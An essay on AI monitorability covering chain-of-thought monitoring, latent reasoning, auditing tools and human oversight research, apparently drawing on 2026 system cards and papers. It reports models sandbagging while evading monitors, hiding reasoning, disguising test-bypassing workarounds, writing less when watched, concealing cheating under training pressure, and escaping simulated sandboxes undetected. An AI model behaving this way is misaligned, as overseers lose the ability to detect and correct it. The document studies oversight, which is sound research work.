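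Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and there is no shortcut. Kimi K3 has 93 layers. If each layer could do two steps, the model would get through 186 steps before it had to write something down. The text must therefore contain some of the intermediate results, where a monitor might find them.

A model doesn't need to write down its reasoning to do a short task. If it can work out 7 × 8 in one pass through its layers, it could write anything beforehand and still answer 56.

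OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of this argument on GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The researchers asked each model to secretly solve a maths problem while doing a programming job. They chose problems that took Astra between 1,000 and 32,000 tokens to solve. Neither model could solve them without a monitor noticing, so Astra doesn't seem able to hide long reasoning in innocent-looking text.

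The protection this gives depends on how much a model can do without writing. For Astra's system card, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tested models on maths competition problems that they had to answer without any written working. Sol could solve half of the problems that take a person 3.6 minutes, and Astra could solve half of those that take 30.9 minutes. AISI noted that Astra's figure may be too high if some of the problems were in its training data. Claude Mythos 5.2 showed a similar improvement over earlier Claude models, which was one of Lindsey's reasons for changing his team's priorities.

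### Legible, faithful and sufficient

A chain of thought is legible if a person can understand it. It is faithful if it agrees with the computation that produced the answer. It is sufficient for monitoring if a reader can tell from it whether the model did what they are worried about. These properties often occur together, but each can occur without the others.

A model's written reasoning can be easy to read without reflecting how the model reached its answer. In one of OpenAI's tests on health questions, the patient's own opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's chain of thought gave what looked like an independent medical reason. Oddly, Astra's final answers mentioned the opinion more often than Sol's did, so in this case an overseer might have learned more from the answer than from the reasoning.

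A chain of thought may also be faithful but hard to read. When OpenAI gave Sol a physics question about decaying particles, the useful part of its reasoning was a single line:

20 × ln(3) ÷ ln(3 ÷ 2) ≈ 54.2 → (A)

This is probably the calculation that led to the answer, and a physicist could check it, but most people wouldn't understand it. AISI found that Astra writes in a more compressed style than Sol. People can generally follow Astra's writing, though it contains more unclear phrases.

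Written reasoning can be readable and accurate but still insufficient for oversight. In coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, Astra often described its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code, while Sol more openly described bypassing the constraint. Astra's description may well have been accurate, but a monitor looking for cheating could miss the workaround.

A monitor can also succeed with text that is partly unfaithful. If a purchasing agent gives a false reason for choosing a supplier but writes that it will skip the approval step, the monitor can still flag the skipped approval.

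### How researchers measure monitorability

Guan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Monitorability*, created the set of tests that OpenAI uses. In each test, one model does a task and a monitor answers a question about what it did. There are three kinds of question:

- In an intervention test, researchers change something in the task, for example by adding a hint, and the monitor has to say whether the change influenced the answer.
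- A process test uses a problem with few possible solutions, such as a proof that needs a particular theorem, and the monitor has to identify the steps the model took.
- In an outcome test, the monitor has to detect a property of the result, such as whether the model cheated.

The score is

g-mean² = share of real cases the monitor catches × share of innocent cases it clears

If a monitor catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs, its score is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags half the runs at random scores 0.25.

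Researchers can then vary what they show the monitor. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* reports that monitoring the chain of thought can be far more effective than monitoring only actions and outputs. But the benefit varies a lot between models. In METR's *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), monitors had to catch agents that were secretly doing a second task. Access to GPT-5's reasoning raised the catch rate by more than 50 percentage points, but access to Claude Sonnet 4.5's made much less difference. This may be because monitors already caught Sonnet very often without its reasoning, or because METR had only summaries of that reasoning.

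A chain of thought is readable without special tools, but only by people the developer allows to see it. Outside overseers often get incomplete summaries instead. During AISI's tests of Astra, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing on long simulated cybersecurity tasks.

### GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

OpenAI released Astra in September 2026 and reported that it was harder to monitor than Sol. The company compared the two models using monitors given only the chain of thought, only the actions, or both. Astra scored lower than Sol at most lengths of reasoning when the monitor had only the chain of thought, and generally lower when it had both. Astra scored higher when the monitor had only the actions.

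Most of the drop came from Astra writing less. Its chains of thought were shorter, more of them were empty or nearly empty, and they often left out the evidence the monitor needed. When OpenAI compared chains of similar length, the gap was smaller for longer chains, but it remained on some tests, including the one on patients' opinions.

The improvement on actions is only partly reassuring. Some of it was real, because Astra's final answers more often acknowledged what had influenced them. But in one test Astra scored better than Sol only because it was worse at concealing a violation, and in two others the difference came mostly from flaws in the test or the monitor.

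Another set of tests measured controllability, which is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters or avoiding certain words. High controllability is an early warning sign because a model that can shape its reasoning on request might also be able to hide something in it. In one example, OpenAI told Astra to think about anything except the question. Astra wrote about a quiet room with a ceramic mug near the window and still answered correctly.

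| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Maths solved without written working (AISI) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Controls its reasoning, at 750 to 1,250 tokens (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Controls its reasoning (AISI's version) | 48% | 93% |

The older GPT-5.5 scored only 1.7% on the test in the middle row. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' poor control over their reasoning as good news for monitoring, and found that this control decreased quickly with further training. In Astra, however, it increased during reinforcement learning (training that rewards successful attempts). For all these models, longer reasoning is harder to control.

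Astra could also use this ability against monitors. When researchers told it to do badly on a test deliberately and hide it, it often got past monitors, and OpenAI concluded that it probably couldn't catch such behaviour reliably. In another experiment, merely telling Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning made it write less, and the monitor then missed some violations. Monitors that could also see its actions did much better in most tests, but not in those on deliberate underperformance, where the actions look like honest mistakes.

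Nearly all of these failures occurred when researchers had told the model to misbehave, so they are evidence of what Astra can do, not what it tends to do. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, partly because Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of 54,000 internal coding tasks. This is encouraging, but if the system that raised the flags relied on the chain of thought, a model that reveals less there would get fewer flags even if it behaved no better. An overseer who finds a plan to cheat in Astra's reasoning should still act on it, but finding no such plan is weaker evidence of good behaviour than it was for Sol.

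### The December 2026 report

AISI published a broader report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), on 2 December 2026. Its *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as how well we can tell what a system is doing, and whether it is working as intended, from its actions, outputs and other evidence. The report concludes that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated". According to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), this conclusion is based on tests that the institute ran before companies released their models.

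凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article, gives several of the report's figures. Without written working, Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. For the models AISI had tested before, the equivalent was at most 6 minutes. The 40-minute figure is higher than the 30.9 minutes in the system card, but both are rough estimates. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning, but they still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words.

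In another experiment, AISI told models to break out of simulated sandboxes, which are environments that restrict what a program can reach, while a monitor saw only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of Claude Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off the monitor, compared with under 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which Mythos refused to try, so it escaped undetected in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos with its safeguards switched off. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

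METR's results suggest that if chains of thought become less informative, overseers who watch actions instead would need strong monitors. When the monitor couldn't see the reasoning, an agent's chance of completing its secret task undetected seemed to depend on how capable the agent was relative to the monitor.

### Can developers reverse the trend?

Developers want some of the changes that make models harder to monitor. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models do more without written reasoning when the base model has lower perplexity, meaning it predicts text better. Some changes to the architecture have the same effect. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability. OpenAI expects models to become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

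draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, argues that every leading laboratory should publish how its base models' perplexity relates to what they can do without written reasoning. The post also mentions a news report that Astra is a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times for each token. If a model with 93 layers ran them three times, it could do as many dependent steps as one with 279 layers before it had to write anything. OpenAI is quite confident that architecture doesn't explain Astra's greater controllability, but that is a separate matter from how much the model can do without writing.

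Other causes are easier to avoid, such as training that rewards a model for how its reasoning looks. The model may then learn to stop mentioning bad behaviour without stopping the behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon. In a small experimental run where training put pressure on the chain of thought, the share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Signs of cheating in its solutions increased by 26%, while words associated with cheating became 61% rarer. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from training, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the start.

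OpenAI is fairly confident that there was no significant pressure of this kind on Astra, so avoiding such pressure may not be enough. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, propose an extra stage of training that rewards a chain of thought for being informative about the model's own output. Suppose a model answers "yes" to a question half the time and "no" the other half. A chain of thought that lets a reader predict the answer would earn a high reward, while one that gives no clue would earn none. The training needs no labels and no monitor, so the model isn't learning to fool one. Monitorability improved in all three models that the team had deliberately made harder to monitor.

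This method is promising, but text that predicts a model's answer doesn't necessarily explain it. For example, "The answer is yes" predicts the answer perfectly but gives no reason for it. The method might work best where a monitor mainly needs to know what a model is about to do.

### Reasoning that is never written

Latent reasoning does away with the text. An ordinary model turns its last hidden state into a token and then reads that token back in. In a common kind of latent reasoning model, the hidden state itself goes back in:

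next input = g(h)

Here h is the last layer's hidden state, and g either leaves it unchanged or applies a learned transformation. Each pass produces one "latent thought", and after a fixed number of them the model starts writing its answer. (The Hierarchical Reasoning Model also reasons in hidden states, but with two modules.)

Feeding a model's hidden state back into its first layer can save computing power, because the model doesn't have to write everything out. It also carries more information from step to step. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, whereas a hidden state can have thousands of numbers. But the text is then no longer the only route from the last layer back to the first, so the model can do a long computation without writing it down.

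To follow a latent reasoning model, an overseer would need a way to read its hidden steps. Earlier researchers thought they had found readable patterns in two such models, Coconut and CODI. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz et al., 2026) tested those claims by looking for the same patterns in models that lacked the feature supposed to cause them.

Coconut's pattern came from puzzles in which the model has to follow links such as "every cat is a mammal" and "every mammal is an animal". After the first latent thoughts, the model seemed to track several possible destinations, and later it concentrated on the ones that led to the answer, which looks like a systematic search. Aswal and colleagues trained a control model on the same curriculum but replaced the latent thoughts with fixed, learned tokens, so that no thought fed into the next. The control model showed the same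 pattern. When they kept the feedback but scrambled the curriculum, the pattern reversed.

When researchers decoded CODI's latent thoughts into tokens on arithmetic problems, they often found correct intermediate results, as if the model were using a scratchpad. But the control model without feedback produced such matches more often than CODI did. A version of GPT-2 trained only to write out its reasoning, with no latent training, showed a similar step-by-step pattern. The paper refers to patterns in "untrained models", which seems to mean models without latent training, since plain GPT-2 showed almost none.

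The researchers then removed the latent thoughts and measured accuracy:

| Model | Link puzzles | Thoughts removed | Arithmetic | Thoughts removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut | 98.0% | 97.8% | 35.7% | 7.7% |
| Coconut, scrambled curriculum | 96.0% | 91.8% | 30.8% | 39.1% |
| CODI | 80.0% | 80.0% | 41.8% | 25.6% |
| Control without feedback | 95.4% | 95.6% | 26.4% | 21.4% |

Coconut's search pattern appeared on the link puzzles, where the model did just as well without the thoughts. An overseer who took the search to be the model's reasoning would have been relying on something the model didn't need. The thoughts clearly mattered in arithmetic, but one model did better without them, so removing thoughts is not a complete test of their influence either. These were small models, mostly based on GPT-2, and the patterns may be more informative in larger ones. But a pattern in the hidden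 steps should count as evidence of reasoning only if it is missing from suitable control models and changing it changes the answer.

Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*. Using models of up to 8 billion parameters, they trained a linear map from latent thoughts to the model's hidden states at the end of each written reasoning step. The map worked well enough that they called the latent thoughts compressed but faithful versions of the written steps.

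They also edited the thoughts. Nudging an early thought in the direction that favoured the correct answer made that answer about 2.8 times as likely on average and changed 24% of the model's answers. Edits based on their findings improved accuracy without retraining. So people can use interpretability to steer a latent reasoner, which could help correct it.

The evidence that the thoughts can be read is weaker. The researchers used the correct answer to choose the direction of the nudge, so the result shows that a thought can influence the answer, but not what the thought meant. Removing all the latent thoughts changed only 10.7% of answers. Transplanting latent thoughts from one problem to another changed 2.5% of answers, while transplanting written reasoning changed 95%. Chang and colleagues still interpret this as the transfer of a plan, because the latent transplants moved the answer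 towards the donor problem's answer more often than the written ones did (48% of cases against 30%).

The linear map was also trained on written reasoning, so it can translate a latent thought only into the kinds of steps found in that reasoning. If a model took a kind of step that nobody had written down, the map would still produce a translation, and an overseer might mistake it for a faithful one.

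## Do people oversee a model better when they can see how it works?

A readable model or chain of thought is useful to overseers only if it helps them do something better. Researchers who test this on people measure at least four outcomes: whether people like an explanation, predict what the model will do, notice when the model is wrong, and make better decisions with the explanation's help. An explanation can improve one of these without improving the others. HiBRIDGE's user study measured mainly whether people liked the explanations. When people named Steerling-8B's concepts from lists of words, they showed that its labels were recognisable, which is not quite any of the four outcomes.

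### Guessing the price of an apartment

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, measured several of these outcomes at once in four experiments with 3,800 people. In the first, 1,250 Americans recruited online estimated the sale prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood. Some had no help, and the rest saw predictions from one of four versions of a linear model. The model used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and its weights were either visible or hidden.

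The researchers built the models to give the same prediction for almost every apartment, and everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. So if one group did better than another, it was because of what its members could see of the model.

Participants practised on ten apartments, learning the true price after each one. For each of twelve new apartments, they then guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were odd. One had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it predicted $1.5 million. The researchers had invented this apartment, so it had no true price, but they were confident that $1.5 million was far too high.

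People who could see the weights of the two-input model were clearly the best at predicting its output. But they didn't follow its predictions any more closely than other people did on the ordinary apartments, where doing so would have helped. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights of either model stayed closer to its bad prediction than people who couldn't. Those who could see the two-input model's weights gave an average estimate of $1.48 million, almost exactly the model's figure.

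Having a model helped people with ordinary apartments, although they would have done better by copying it. On the other odd apartment, which was real, people without a model made the most accurate estimates, and people who could see the model's weights did worse than those who couldn't.

Participants' reported confidence in the model didn't reliably match how much they followed it. In the first experiment, people with the visible two-input model reported a quarter of a point more confidence on a five-point scale than people with the hidden eight-input one, but they didn't follow it more. The difference in confidence disappeared in the second experiment. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues also mention a 2018 study by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people became more willing to use a system when they could adjust it, even though the adjustments had no effect.

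### Why seeing more can mean noticing less

The team had expected visible weights to help people catch mistakes, so it ran further experiments to find out what had gone wrong:

| Experiment | People | What was new | Did visible weights make big mistakes harder to correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices a tenth as high, closer to the US median | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No difference found |
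| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning about odd apartments | Yes without the warning, no with it |

One possible explanation is anchoring, the tendency for an estimate to stay close to a number already in view. In the first two experiments, people could still see their own guess of the model's prediction when they gave their final estimate. Someone who knows the formula will guess about $1.5 million, while someone who doesn't may assume that the model accounts for the strange layout and guess less, which happens to be a better starting point for the final estimate.

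The other explanation is information overload. A person studying the weights has less attention left for the apartment and may not notice that it has three bathrooms and one bedroom.

In the third experiment, people estimated the prices of all twelve apartments before they knew there would be a model. This gave them a reason to look at each apartment carefully, and their anchor was now their own estimate of the price. The researchers also calculated the weight of advice:

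weight = |final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who first estimates $1 million, sees a prediction of $1.5 million and revises their estimate to $1.2 million has moved 40% of the way to the prediction, which gives it a weight of 0.4. Showing people the model's own weights made no significant difference to how far they moved toward its predictions, or to how well they corrected its mistakes.

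In the fourth experiment, participants no longer guessed the model's prediction. Seeing the weights still made people worse at correcting mistakes, so that kind of anchoring can't be the whole explanation. Half the participants also saw a red message saying that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message helped people whether or not they could see the weights, and it eliminated the difference between those with visible weights and those without.

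This fits the overload explanation, although nobody measured attention directly. In the first two experiments, people who saw all eight weights were worse than the other groups at predicting the model, and their own estimates were less accurate, which also fits the explanation.

The participants were members of the public earning a few dollars. Professional overseers should have more training and more at stake, but expertise may not be enough. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues cite a 2020 study in which Kaur and colleagues watched data scientists use two interpretability tools, one for additive models and one for Shapley values. The data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them.

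### Reading what a language model writes

A linear model with two inputs is about as simple as a model can be. Newer experiments test how well people understand a language model's written reasoning, and the results aren't encouraging either.

*Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025) asked 80 people multiple-choice questions about which steps in a model's reasoning depended on which others. Nobody got more than 50% right. A scientific background, frequent use of AI, familiarity with reasoning texts and longer thinking made no difference. The paper concludes that the problem is "not merely educational". That may go too far, since familiarity with reasoning texts is not the same as practice at this task with feedback. But the results suggest that an overseer who finds a chain of thought easy to follow may misunderstand how its steps are connected.

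People also check reasoning less carefully when they agree with its conclusion. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) gave participants chains of thought that contained deliberate errors. Their trust depended mostly on whether they agreed with the model's answer, and those who agreed were less likely to find the error. Omissions were the hardest errors to detect, which is worrying because they were also a large part of why GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor.

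Wording matters as well. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) found that people relied on confidently worded answers about 65% of the time. The paper estimates the risk of over-reliance, which means relying on a model when it is wrong, by multiplying two shares:

risk = share of confident answers that are wrong × share of confident answers that people rely on

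If 15% of a model's confident answers are wrong, the risk is 0.15 × 0.65, or about 10%. That is roughly what the paper found for GPT-4o, while the figure for the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B was 40%. Newer models may make fewer confident mistakes. The formula also assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as on right ones, which is plausible when they can judge an answer only by its wording, but less so for an expert who can check it.

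*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides proposed remedies into those that get people to consider the evidence for themselves and those that help them understand the system and how reliable it is. The apartment experiments seem to favour the first group. Showing people the model's weights is meant to help them understand the system, but it didn't help them catch mistakes. Making an estimate first, or reading a warning about the apartment, directs people to the evidence. But overseers can only make an estimate first on tasks that a person can do reasonably well without the model.

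### What European law asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets transparency and oversight rules for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 13 requires providers to make these systems transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. The text on the European Commission's *Article 13* page requires instructions rather than a model that people can read. The instructions must give, among other things, the system's purpose, its accuracy and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect that accuracy. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, but only "where applicable".

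Article 14 adds that overseers must be able to detect anomalies and remain aware that they may rely too much on the output. In the apartment experiments, participants who saw the weights had the model's complete formula, a plain-English description and ten practice rounds with the true prices. That is more than Article 13 requires a provider to disclose about how a model works, yet they were worse at correcting the model's biggest mistakes than participants who didn't see the weights.

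Knowing about over-reliance in general may not help much with a particular case. The warning that worked was specific and appeared next to the odd apartment. Article 14 leaves room for such warnings because it mentions "human-machine interface tools", and a provider could display the circumstances listed in its instructions as on-screen warnings. But somebody has to anticipate which inputs will be unusual, which is easy when the inputs are numbers of bedrooms and bathrooms and much harder when a system accepts any text or image.

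Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Under the European Commission's text, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, though the law allows exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum. Suppose each person misses 30% of false matches. Both will miss 9% if their mistakes are independent, but they could both miss close to 30% if the same display misleads them in the same way. The second check is therefore much more useful if the second person sees the evidence before the system's verdict.

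None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July, partly because the technical standards were late. Articles 13 and 14 now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk systems covered by EU product legislation. Systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Providers of new systems therefore have at least a year to test whether their oversight measures work for real users, although neither article requires this.

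### Giving overseers a team and an AI auditor

Several people often share the job of overseeing a model, and they don't all need the same explanation. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* (Orgad, Barez and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes between developers, who might use an explanation to change the training data, and clinicians, who need to know which medical facts a diagnosis depends on. These groups can help each other. For example, a clinician who reports that an explanation keeps changing may help an engineer find a fault in the model.

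A team can divide up the reading, but large models produce far too much for any team to read. Developers therefore also give the job to AI agents, and researchers have tested these more systematically than human auditors. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or deferring too much to users, and to avoid admitting them. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and then made ten guesses about what it was hiding. The run counted as a success if any guess was right:

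| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat and varied texts for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat and varied prompts for which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat and activations steered towards honesty | 22.3% |

The two most successful methods in the table use a second AI model to write many different prompts, and the agent reads the replies. Neither method involves looking inside the model being tested. Tools that read or change activations helped on some models. They raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. They made almost no difference on models that had learned from example conversations.

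Sheshadri and colleagues also found that a tool could produce good evidence without helping the agent. Sometimes the agent hardly used the tool. At other times it couldn't separate useful output from noise, or it saw the right evidence but didn't work out what it meant. Much the same seems to have happened to the people looking at apartments, who could see the weight for bathrooms and still accepted the price.

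The success rates overstate how much the agents help, because when an agent makes one correct guess and nine wrong ones, a person still has to find the correct one. The models were also trained to have a single odd behaviour, and real faults may be less distinct.

### When the explainer is itself a model

Activation oracles and similar tools give fluent written answers to questions about a model's activations, so overseers need a way to check those answers. They can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing the supposed cause. They can also check whether it adds anything, since even an accurate explanation is useless if it only repeats what is already in the conversation.

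Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested three such tools in this way. They first needed behaviours with known causes, which they found with a mostly automated procedure:

1. Run a model on tens of thousands of prompts, 30 times each.
2. Have a second model pick out unexpected behaviour.
3. Have an AI agent edit the prompt in 5 to 15 ways and measure how often the behaviour still occurs.
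4. Have another model judge how well these experiments support the agent's explanation.

For example, Google's Gemma 3 27B described a short program that picks random numbers and gave the wrong range in 26 of 30 responses. The program's two settings were misleadingly named "max" and "min". When the agent renamed them "a" and "b", the mistake appeared in only one of 30 responses.

The researchers turned these experiments into claims, each of which says that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs. An AI predictor read the original conversation and estimated the probability that each claim was true. It could also consult one of three explainers up to five times. One was an activation oracle, another was the two-copy method that Anthropic used to audit Claude Opus 4.6, and the third listed active features from a sparse autoencoder with their descriptions. The scores below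 are the chance that the predictor gives a true claim a higher probability than a false one, so guessing would score 0.5:

| What the predictor saw | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.819 | 0.793 | 0.814 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.784 | 0.810 |
| With two-copy method | 0.812 | 0.654 | 0.808 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.809 | 0.746 | 0.812 |

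None of the explainers helped any of the predictors, and two of them made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. The result is more convincing because all four researchers had helped develop activation oracles, and three had also worked on the two-copy method.

The explanations usually mentioned both the behaviour and what the edit would change, but they hardly ever connected the two. Of 479 edits that changed the behaviour, the two-copy method's descriptions stated the connection explicitly for three. They also made Claude more inclined to think that an edit wouldn't change the behaviour. Claude's accuracy fell from 73% to 63% on edits that did change it and rose from 74% to 81% on edits that didn't. The overall score barely changed, but Claude became worse at recognising causes, which is what an overseer investigating a failure would want it to do.

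One case shows how a plausible explanation can mislead. A user asked what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, and Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which the user hadn't mentioned. Gemma had copied the name from the default setting of an unrelated tool. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the two-copy method's explanation was that Gemma was thinking of examples of famous streamers. The predictor had correctly thought that changing the default would probably matter, but after reading this explanation it lowered its probability from 56% to 32%.

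The predictors were AI agents, and people might use the explanations differently. Anyone could also test the causes of these behaviours by editing the prompt, so nobody would need an explainer for them. Explainers are most valuable for questions that no simple edit can settle, such as whether a model internally represents a conversation as a test without mentioning it. Explainers have done better at finding behaviours that researchers trained into a model, perhaps because the activations then contain something unrelated to the conversation.

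Even so, the result makes an explainer harder to trust when there is no other way to check it. It also weakens the case for using explainers to suggest hypotheses. Karvonen and colleagues looked at four published cases in which the two-copy method had suggested the cause of a strange behaviour. Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone.

Asking a model to explain itself doesn't avoid these problems. The team trained models to predict how edits would affect their own behaviour, but these models did no better than others trained on the same data. When the team trained models to explain their behaviour in their own words, the explanations helped weak models predict what would happen but misled strong ones, because the explanations were confident, specific and often wrong. So it may not be safe to test an explainer on one kind of reader and then give it to another.

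### Judging explanations by the decisions they improve

Orgad and colleagues propose judging interpretability research by what people can do with it. They call work actionable if it leads to decisions that people would not otherwise have made and that serve a goal outside interpretability, such as safety. They rate work on how precisely it specifies an action and how well that action has been tested. A new method should have to beat simple alternatives, such as rewriting the prompt, as well as other interpretability methods.

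The test of explanations meant to help users is whether they improve people's decisions, much as in Doshi-Velez and Kim's application-grounded evaluation. Orgad and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Spillner and colleagues as evidence that explanations don't reliably improve decisions. By this standard, the most useful thing participants saw in the apartment experiments was the red warning, which didn't explain the model.

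The main objection is that this standard could take resources away from basic research. David Bau, an interpretability researcher, argued in 2025 that curiosity should guide much of the field, because nobody knows yet which techniques will prove useful. One of the paper's own examples supports him. Researchers studying how transformers pick up patterns from their input found small mechanisms called induction heads, and that discovery later influenced the design of Mamba, a different kind of language model.

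Orgad and colleagues say they don't disagree with Bau. They want researchers to keep track of actionability, without requiring every project to have an immediate use. This is sensible, but a measure that reviewers and funders use tends to become a requirement, even if its inventors didn't intend it to. Actionability seems better suited to deciding whether a hospital or a safety team should rely on an explanation than to deciding which research to fund.

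It also matters which decisions researchers test. On the ten ordinary apartments, people's estimates were about equally accurate with all four versions of the model. Only the tests on odd apartments showed that visible weights could make people accept a big mistake.
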